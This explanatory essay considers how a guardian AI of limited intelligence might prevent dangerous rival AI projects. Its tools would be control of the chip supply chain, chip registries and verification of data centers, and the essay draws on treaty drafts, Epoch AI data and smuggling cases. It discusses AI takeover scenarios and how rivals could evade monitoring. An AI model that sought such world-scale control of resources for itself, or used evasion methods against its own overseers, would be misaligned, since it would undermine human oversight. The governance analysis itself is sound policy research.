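# Control of chips, data centers and energy as a substitute for a smarter guardian AI

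## What a guardian AI is, and how control of resources could replace greater intelligence

A guardian AI is a proposed AI that would prevent anyone from creating another AI that could overpower it or cause a catastrophe. No guardian exists. A rival project is an attempt by a government, company, small group or another AI to build an AI that the guardian could not contain. The proposals come from a long debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and about what to do if people learn to build it before they learn to make it safe. A treaty or law could forbid building it, but advocates of a guardian doubt that human institutions could enforce such a ban, and would have an AI enforce it.

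A guardian AI could stay dominant by being smarter than every rival, but a very intelligent guardian raises the same safety problem it is supposed to postpone. Some proposals therefore include a capability cap, a limit on how intelligent the guardian may become. A capped guardian cannot count on being smarter than its rivals forever, so it needs another way to stay dominant. The main candidate is control over the chips, data centers and electricity that every AI project uses, together with enough surveillance that nobody can develop AI in secret.

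### Three proposals and what each relies on

The best-known design is the AI Nanny, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) describes a program with general intelligence somewhat above the human level, connected to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a very large number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation. Its built-in goals include preventing technologies that would threaten its work and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It is also strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Goertzel wants the Nanny to delay the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people understand how to bring it about well. His academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*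 (2012), also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

Goertzel calls this machine "mildly superhuman", but he explains that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Much of his case depends on that large gap.

Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks, argues that a Nanny that clever would already be a superintelligence, and its makers would face all the usual problems of controlling one. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he looks for the simplest system that could do the job and proposes one without general intelligence. Its strength would come from access to large amounts of data and other resources. His historical model is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that British codebreakers used against the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Without any understanding of the war, the bombe tested guesses about the cipher settings faster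 than people could, which was enough to give the British access to German secrets.

In Turchin's plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower gains an advantage of this kind, uses it to take control of the world, and sets up what he calls AI Police: monitoring instruments in every research center capable of dangerous work, plus software that searches for people and organizations doing it elsewhere. He does not recommend the plan. It amounts to a war against everyone else without an overwhelming advantage, and he expects any such advantage to last about a year at most. The resulting global government could become corrupt or totalitarian. He also warns that a regime that refuses to develop more advanced AI may fail to foresee later dangers.

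A more recent proposal, Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), puts no cap on the capability of the guardian, an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the political philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that does little besides protect people from violence and theft. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of comparably powerful AIs that are not aligned with it. It would either block training runs that might produce such AIs or audit the results. Neyman wants the watchman to improve itself, partly so that it can let everyone else build stronger systems as it becomes more capable. He expects keeping the peace to be fairly easy because the watchman will be by far the most capable AI in existence.

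The watchman's safety therefore depends on Neyman's explicit assumption that people have more or less worked out how to train AIs they can trust. If that is true, capping the guardian's intelligence would limit it needlessly. The argument for a cap, and for finding a substitute for intelligence, is strongest if the assumption is false, because a self-improving guardian that controls the world's weapons is about the worst system in which to discover the mistake.

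### The chimpanzee reply

Goertzel anticipated the objection that if someone created a technology smarter than the Nanny, the Nanny might not recognize it in time to stop it. He answered by comparing the Nanny to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The person can see where a project is heading well before the chimpanzees can, and can step in at any time.

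This is a good answer for the machine he describes, but it depends on the machine being more intelligent than those it supervises. A guardian only about as intelligent as the best human researchers, or as the AI systems they are allowed to use, lacks this advantage. The researchers can guess what it looks for and disguise their work. They may also use a method it has never considered, in which case it could inspect all their notes and still fail to see that the project leads to a mind greater than its own.

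Even Goertzel's Nanny depends on holding its lead from the start. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone managed to "sneak past its defenses" and create one. The Nanny's lead protects it from rivals, and it keeps that lead by suppressing them. If one rival project succeeded, the Nanny could not catch up, because of its inhibition against rapid self-improvement.

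### The substitution claim

If greater intelligence is not available, the guardian needs an argument that does not use it. That argument can be put in one sentence: **a guardian need not be smarter than its rivals if no rival can gather the means to become smarter than the guardian.**

A guardian AI that controls chips, data centers and energy has to beat the project trying to build a superintelligence, whereas one that waits until a superintelligence exists has to beat the superintelligence itself. The project still consists of people and whatever AI tools they already have. It may be clever, but not yet overwhelmingly so, and it has to acquire, power and cool physical chips before it becomes more dangerous.

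For control of resources to replace greater intelligence, a dangerous AI must need some input that the guardian can monitor and withhold. The guardian must already control that input when the first dangerous project begins, because withholding supplies does not stop a superior AI that is already running. It must also be good enough at finding hidden projects that rivals cannot easily evade its control. A later section covers whether a large advantage in resources can make up for lower intelligence.

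A guardian AI may not need great intelligence for some of its work. Counting things, comparing records and watching the same site every hour for ten years take patience and numbers more than brilliance, and a guardian can run many copies of itself. Turchin says his AI Police would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots. A reader commenting on Neyman's post noted that a human inspector cannot forget what he saw in a secret laboratory, whereas the operators of an AI inspector can wipe its memory and release only its report on the subject it was sent to check. Another reader replied that nobody would believe, by default, that the searches were confined to that subject. Both seem right, since the technical advantage is real but of little use until outsiders can confirm that the operators wipe the memory.

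### Why compute is the input to control

Building an AI takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, called compute. The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training is the computation that produces an AI model. A program processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. People measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model when someone gives it a task.

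Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the relatively coarse number format common in AI work. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips that together match the speed of one H100. The unit is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data with one another, and either can limit a large training run.

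Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, where they compare compute with the other ingredients of AI. They start from the fact that compute is physical. Training a leading model typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips in a building that may cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need its own negotiations over electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They concede that some could be underground or inside other industrial plants, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

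One party can also keep chips from another. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and while one project uses a chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. Ideas are harder to control because once a paper is on the internet, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Data is also easy to copy. People are even harder to govern, partly because nobody can measure talent reliably and partly because a decent society does not confine its researchers.

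An inspector can also count chips, look up their speed, and work out from those figures what a data center could train, which a guardian needs to know. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts the share of the most advanced AI chips made by a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, at about 90 percent. That concentration makes it conceivable to cut off the supply at its source, which the next section discusses.

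Controlling compute does not cover every danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that a specialized model trained with little compute can still be dangerous, and that better algorithms and hardware weaken any control based on counting chips. But they show that compute is easier to see, withhold and measure than anything else that goes into an AI.

An AI model is also much easier to control before training than after. A finished model's weights are a file, so anyone who steals it or downloads a leaked copy has the model without having to train it, and a single copy runs on relatively little hardware. If a guardian arrives even one day after a successful training run, controlling the chips may no longer matter.

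### Find, stop, build

That requirement can be written as an inequality, and everything a guardian does with chips, inspections or surveillance serves to keep it true:

time to find + time to stop < time to build

Time to find starts when the rival project begins its training and ends when the guardian knows that the project exists and where it is. Time to stop runs from that discovery until the project's chips have actually ceased computing, which takes in any deciding, warning, negotiating and use of force. Time to build also starts when the training begins, and it ends when the rival has its dangerous model. For the training run itself there is a simple formula:

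time to build = F / (n × r × u)

F is the number of FLOP needed, n is the number of chips, r is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the project achieves. This share is always less than 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, or idle after a fault.

Suppose that a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP and that a rival has hidden 10,000 H100s running at u = 0.4. Together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. Dividing 10^26 by that gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The guardian has a little over nine months. The same arithmetic for other sizes, still at u = 0.4, looks like this:

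| FLOP needed (F) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 290 days |

Rearranged, the formula gives the largest hidden cluster that a guardian can safely overlook. If the guardian needs 60 days to find a project and 30 days to stop it, then at F = 10^26 it can tolerate any cluster below about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because a smaller cluster would take more than 90 days to finish. Control of chips is supposed to spare the guardian the need for great intelligence in this way. The guardian has to keep small projects small, or notice within three months when one grows, but it does not have to understand what they are doing.

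The formula assumes the chips are already installed. A project that still has to buy them, construct a building and connect power needs more time, and each step is visible to some degree. Experiments before the final run also take time and compute. All of this favors the guardian, but the inequality has to hold for every attempt by every rival project for as long as the guardian serves.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches nearly the same condition with an economic model of an agreement between states. In the model, two countries pause the development of advanced AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to notice and restart its own program before the follower overtakes it. The time available, which Gan calls the response window, is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. A guardian would shut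 the follower's project down instead of racing it, but the subtraction is the same. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time shrinks, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same, because their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months and a program that starts later runs faster.

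The effect could be harsher for a guardian. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles the pace of research. The formula for a single training run has no diminishing returns, so each doubling of n × r halves the time to build. If a rival can divert a fixed share of a chip stock that doubles every six months, the 290 days in the example fall to about 72 after one year. A guardian therefore has to limit the growth of the world's chip stock or get faster at finding and stopping rivals.

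Gan's states also have an easier task because they only need to deter. In the model, discoveries of cheating come at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032 per month catches only about 32 percent of secret programs, but that is enough to keep the follower honest, because a country that is caught ends up in a race that leaves it worse off. A guardian whose failure could mean catastrophe can't accept a 68 percent chance that a determined cheat succeeds, and some rivals (a fanatical group, or an AI system with nothing to lose) may not respond to threats at all. Cutting the chance of a miss to 1 percent in the same 12 months requires a rate of about 0.38 per month, about twelve times as high. With the 5.7-month window, it requires about 0.8.

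An AI that runs continuously can help here, because more copies looking at more sites raise m, and an AI with standing authority to act can shorten the delay between a discovery and the response. In Gan's example, the agreement remains workable until month 18.9 if the response is immediate, until month 14.8 if it takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Faster decisions do not solve the separate problem of how a guardian would physically stop anything.

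Even a diligent guardian cannot know F, the amount of computation needed to build the AI it is meant to prevent, because nobody has built that AI. The example uses 10^26 only for convenience. F also falls over time as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists such progress among the developments that could make verification much harder. A rival that has found a better method knows that its own F is low, while the guardian still sets its limits by the methods it knows about. The guardian could try to discover better methods first, but that is itself research into how to build a dangerous AI with less compute, and a capped guardian may not be clever enough to do it.

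The remaining option is to assume a low F for safety, but this proportionally shrinks the largest cluster that the guardian can ignore. If the guardian has 90 days to find and stop a project, assuming F = 10^25 lowers the limit from 32,000 H100-equivalents to 3,200. At F = 10^24 the limit is about 320, or forty servers of eight chips each.

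## Control of the chip supply chain

A guardian has to know how many AI chips exist and who has them before it can notice a hidden cluster of 32,000 H100-equivalents, let alone one of 320. Chips are easiest to count where they are made. Making semiconductors can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialized chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). At several stages, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Such a stage is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut off everyone who depends on it.

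### The stages of the chain

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for many AI inputs, and the last column below converts the scores to numbers of equal-sized companies.

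| Stage | Main suppliers | Governments with authority | Equal-sized companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, US | 1.0 |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan, US | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, US | 1.2 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | US, China | 2.1 |
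| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | US, Taiwan, China | many |
| Cloud operators | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others | US, China | 7.1 |

The fabrication and design rows are not Akimitsu's. The fabrication figure assumes that TSMC has 90 percent of the market, and the design figure applies the same formula to the late-2025 shipments shown in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic on AI chip sales.

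Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government licenses the exports, and the United States can also restrict them because the machines contain American components. ASML needed about two decades to get from laboratory experiments to a machine that chip plants could rely on. A rival that knows it can be done might be faster, but would still need years. Cutting off sales of new machines acts slowly, because the ones a rival already owns keep working while parts and service last. Its yearly output stays roughly level, but it can't easily expand or make better chips. The best example is the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as stuck at the 7-nanometer generation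 because of American and allied controls on equipment.

A customer that TSMC drops would receive its last processors within months, because a wafer spends roughly three months in the plant. Samsung and Intel are the only alternatives at a similar level. A new plant takes about three years to build and longer to get running well, and a rival without EUV machines could build only an older kind. Inspectors would have few plants to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of plants that matter for AI chips at fewer than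 20.

A processor is of little use for large-scale AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Packaging then joins processor and memory on a shared base. A manufacturer's yearly output cannot exceed what its scarcest ingredient allows:

chips per year = min(P, M / m, K)

The scarcest of three things limits how many AI chips a rival can finish, namely working processors, memory stacks, and the packaging capacity to join them. A rival that makes a million processors in a year but can get memory for only 300,000 chips can finish only 300,000. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, seems to be in roughly this position, and its domestic memory supplier is unlikely to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities before 2027 or 2028. Packaging is probably easier to learn than EUV lithography, and might take a rival two or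 three years. Until then, a rival that TSMC refused to serve could package almost no chips.

The formula takes a minimum, so a guardian doesn't need to control every stage. Complete control of memory would be enough to stop a rival's production. But the guardian would have to refuse supply, because raising prices would achieve little. Akimitsu points out that each upstream input is such a small share of the final cost that even a steep rise in its price barely changes the price of the product.

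Chip design is harder to control because a design is information. A rival needs design software, which is mostly American, and several years of work by good engineers, but Huawei shows that a company can do this under sanctions. Cutting off an Nvidia customer stops deliveries at once, but the customer can then look for another designer or a smuggler. Assembling servers is easier than designing chips, and a rival refused by Dell could probably find or set up another assembler within months. Server makers are useful to the guardian mainly because they know who bought the chips.

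Western countries do not control every part of the chip supply chain. Chinese companies produce nearly all the world's gallium, a metal that some semiconductors need, and Akimitsu's index for it is close to 9,800. He also finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the ore is less concentrated than the refining. Other countries could therefore build refineries if they paid for them. They could also build chip plants, though that would take longer and cost more.

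Nobody has rebuilt the entire chip supply chain from scratch, so any estimate of how long it would take is rough. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to develop superintelligence. The agreement they propose leaves both in place, and they admit that this makes the breakout time, the period between breaking the rules and finishing a dangerous system, much shorter.

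### How a chip registry works

A chip registry records who holds each AI chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. Inspectors would locate each chip once, by visiting the data center or by watching the plant that makes it. After that, cameras, or devices built into the chips, would confirm that the chips stay at their recorded locations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips to uranium, which governments learned to account for in the nuclear age. It recommends that states watch shipments, track inventories and check that obsolete chips are out of use.

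The draft treaty gives each member country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility. The country must send an international technical body a list with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the equipment that links them, and update it at least every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the body certifies their destruction, so nobody can write off chips as scrap and repair them later. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years, under optimistic assumptions, to perform the 10^24 FLOP at which the treaty bans training outright.

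New chips go on the list before they leave the factory. Monitoring starts with the production of memory and processors and follows the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. The rest is bookkeeping:

missing chips = opening inventory + new production − certified destruction − chips that inspectors can find

The treaty's initial chip inventory would draw partly on several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

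New production is hard to count because every chip plant discards some defective processors, and only the plant knows exactly how many. A manager could slightly overreport defects and sell the working processors counted as defective. The stolen processors would still need memory and packaging, which other plants, often in other countries, record separately. This is a good reason to monitor several stages, even though controlling one would be enough to cut off supply.

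An AI of limited intelligence could keep a registry of chips better than people could. It could read every processor's test result directly from the machines, compare the results with that week's deliveries of memory stacks, and track each serial number through every sale. It would not take bribes. But it would still depend on sensors and records that people install and can tamper with, and false data would make the registry wrong.

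### Old chips and new chips

Controlling every chip plant in the world would not cover the chips that companies have already sold. Some plans leave these chips uncontrolled because the world's stock grows so fast that old chips soon become a small part of it. Scher and colleagues reject this argument because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock.

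Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and were running about 16 million of them. An earlier count in its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave just over 15 million. Epoch AI has since found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Voronoi's graphic shows sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept to that trend, buyers would add about 33 million during 2026, bringing the total to 53 million.

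Suppose 1 percent of the stock is missing. One H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second at u = 0.4, the share of top speed used in the earlier examples, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Missing 1 percent | FLOP in one year | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million (earlier estimate) | 150,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 19 days |
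| 20 million (end of 2025) | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 14 days |
| 53 million (end of 2026, on trend) | 530,000 | 6.7 × 10^27 | 5 days |

A registry that accounts for 99 percent of chips would still miss about 200,000, enough for a rival who had them in one place to complete 25 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. In the earlier example, a guardian that took 90 days to find and stop a project could overlook at most 32,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.16 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, so the registry would have to be 99.84 percent complete, or 99.98 percent if a dangerous model needs only 10^25 FLOP. These figures assume that one rival holds all the missing chips and can make them work together. Later sections cover how hard that is when the chips are at one site and when they are scattered in small groups.

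The percentage also becomes misleading as the total stock of chips grows. If 200,000 chips went missing in 2025 and none afterwards, they would be 1 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 and less than 0.4 percent a year later, but they could still perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

These figures are estimates of nominal capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips. Switching to the 16-bit arithmetic used here would usually change little, because most chips slow down in proportion to the length of the numbers. AI chips last only several years, which helps a guardian in the long run, but until the missing chips wear out, better methods make each of them more useful to a rival.

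### The export controls as a test

Nobody has tried to register every AI chip. The nearest real test is the US attempt to keep the best ones out of China. Since 2022, the Commerce Department has required licenses to export advanced chips to China, including chips made abroad with American technology. Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale, and researchers have tried several ways to measure how many chips got through.

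CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) presents work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using a probabilistic model based on public evidence, they estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same goods twice.

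Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents documented as diverted or missing by the end of 2025 in indictments and investigative reporting. Because much smuggling goes unnoticed, Epoch estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Customs records also point to smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Different accounting rules might explain part of the gap, but smuggling is the more natural explanation for most of it.

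The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, with a range of about 1.5 to 8 percent. Even the low end is nine times the 0.16 percent that the guardian could tolerate losing. The smuggled chips are probably spread over many buyers rather than gathered in one secret cluster.

The Los Angeles Times, in *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), reports that prosecutors charged a company owner with telling manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no license, and then shipping the servers to China. One order covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, that is about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little under a year.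 The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, and the arrest came in October 2026. If a single rival project had bought all the chips, it would have had time to complete that much computation before the arrest.

Other cases involve insiders, which matters for a registry because the people who would supply its data sometimes have the best opportunity to steal chips. In March 2026, American authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips, and he pleaded not guilty. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure.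 EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists relabeled goods and legitimate-looking companies among the alleged methods.

Detection can come well before enforcement. Commerce Department systems flagged suspicious activity at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers that month. By the time of the joint statement described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation, but nobody had announced charges against the company. According to the statement, six smuggling investigations under the current administration involved 17 defendants. A guardian AI could shorten some of these delays. For example, Epoch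 published the mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese customs records in September 2026, for trade that began in 2024, whereas a guardian could compare those records every day. But it would still need legal authority, or something stronger, to enter a warehouse in another country.

A registry's loss rate could differ from 3 percent, because the export controls left large gaps on purpose. Dealers could send the best chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, no public body kept a list of serial numbers, and Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centers. In late 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close some of these gaps by announcing that advanced chips would need a license for five more countries, with an exception for firms headquartered in the United States. A universal registry would start without those gaps, but it would also face rivals with a stronger motive than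 resale profits.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

American policy on legal chip sales to China has changed more than once. Nvidia used to sell China the H20, which it had slowed down to comply with export rules. When Washington tightened the rules on the H20, official exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, at least on paper. President Trump relaxed some of the controls in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported in April that Nvidia was preparing to export the H200. That chip computes about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so China could soon legally import the kind of chip that smugglers had been selling at a premium.

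A guardian would face the same dilemma. Selling chips adds to the stock it has to watch, but refusing to sell them encourages the buyer to build its own supply chain, with plants that the guardian may not control. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments work to keep today's supply chain narrow and sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept future inspections. The draft treaty follows the same logic. It presumes approval for sales of chips between members but requires every member of its governing council to consent to a sale of chipmaking equipment, because a chip wears out in a few years but a chip plant can produce them for many more.

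China is a long way from replacing the Western chip supply chain. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed, very generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's actual share was similar in the last quarter of 2025, when it shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.5 percent of Nvidia's 2.96 million. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Huawei's chips have many defects and that the supply is split among many developers.

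The falling percentage helps a government that wants to stay ahead, but a guardian would still face a rising number of chips that it does not control. At its late 2025 rate, Huawei would ship about 530,000 H100-equivalents in a year, and these could perform 6.7 × 10^27 FLOP a year at u = 0.4. Even at half their rated speed, they could complete more than 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP. A chain that supplies about 3 percent of the world's AI chips is therefore already far too large for a guardian to leave outside its control.

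Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chip production is. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time, by Epoch's count, or under 10 percent if its median estimate of smuggled chips is right. Neither share includes chips they rent abroad.

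The six-month gap does not show whether the controls work, though people cite it as proof of both success and failure. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have drawn level or taken the lead, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The gap might also have other causes, such as a later start. Comparing only the best models also misses much of what extra chips provide, such as more experiments and more users served at once.

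The lag shows that a developer with a small fraction of the world's chips can stay within about half a year of the leaders. If the leaders stopped at a safe level and the follower didn't, the follower's shortage of chips would delay it by months but not keep it below the dangerous level. However, a follower today learns from the leaders' published research and can train on their models' answers. A rival working in secret after everyone else had stopped would have no leader to copy and might progress more slowly than Chinese companies do now, which would help the guardian.

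### Who would have to hand over the levers

A guardian would need several governments to give up control over some of their most valuable assets. The Netherlands would have to let it veto ASML's exports, Taiwan and South Korea would have to open TSMC's plants and the Korean memory makers' plants to it, and China would have to bring Huawei and SMIC into the system. Taiwan's unusual legal position is less of an obstacle than it looks, because Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It does so under a separate arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency, which Scher and colleagues suggest copying for chips. The treaty they propose gives the United States and China seats on a council whose members can each veto the technical body's decisions, so a guardian bound by such a council could not act against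 either country without its consent.

Most AI chips already installed are within reach of US law. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An order to a handful of chip owners could therefore shut down two of the leading developers, at least until they found chips elsewhere.

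American companies also run many data centers in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at RAND, uses public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. The researchers looked at who operates each project because a government can claim legal authority over its own companies wherever they work. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing power. Chinese companies operate 5 percent by value, and companies from the host country operate 11 percent. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 percent.

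They combine this with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The United States might have a legal claim on about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. Richardson and colleagues treat this figure as a first approximation. Their data end in 2024, rely on public announcements, and almost certainly undercount China, which would make 76 percent too high. The figure could instead be too low, because some operators are unknown and American companies account for about three quarters of the value where the operator is known. A legal claim is also weaker than control, because a country that hosts a data center has its own claim on it, and a company cannot obey both governments if their orders conflict.

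If the estimate is roughly right, a single government could give a guardian control over most of the world's AI chips by ordering its own companies to share their records and obey the guardian's refusals. The other 24 percent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would be about 4.8 million, or 150 times the size of the cluster that the guardian in the earlier example could safely overlook. To cover those chips, an American guardian would need China and many smaller countries to join, or would have to watch the chips without their owners' help.

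Governments that give a guardian AI control of the chip supply may want to keep control of the guardian's own supply. The guardian runs on chips and needs new ones as the old ones fail, so governments could enforce its capability cap from outside by limiting how much hardware it receives. They lose this safeguard if the guardian's authority over chip plants includes the right to supply itself.

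## Checking what declared data centers compute

A rival could train a dangerous model in a data center whose chips are all registered. So the guardian has to check that the chips are still where their owner says they are and that they do only the work the owner has declared. Researchers call this verification. Most proposals draw on four methods: timing signals to locate chips, issuing licenses that expire, installing devices that record traffic, and rerunning a random sample of the declared work.

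### Timing signals to locate a chip

GPS is a poor way to locate an AI chip. Smugglers can forge the signals, and the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data center, according to Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;*, a Greek explainer on chip smuggling. Some experts prefer to locate a chip by timing its answers to trusted servers around the world.

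A server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number keeps the owner from preparing the answer in advance. The server measures the time t between sending the number and receiving the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = c × t / 2

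where c is the speed of light, 300 kilometers per millisecond. An answer after 2 milliseconds places the chip within 300 kilometers of the server.

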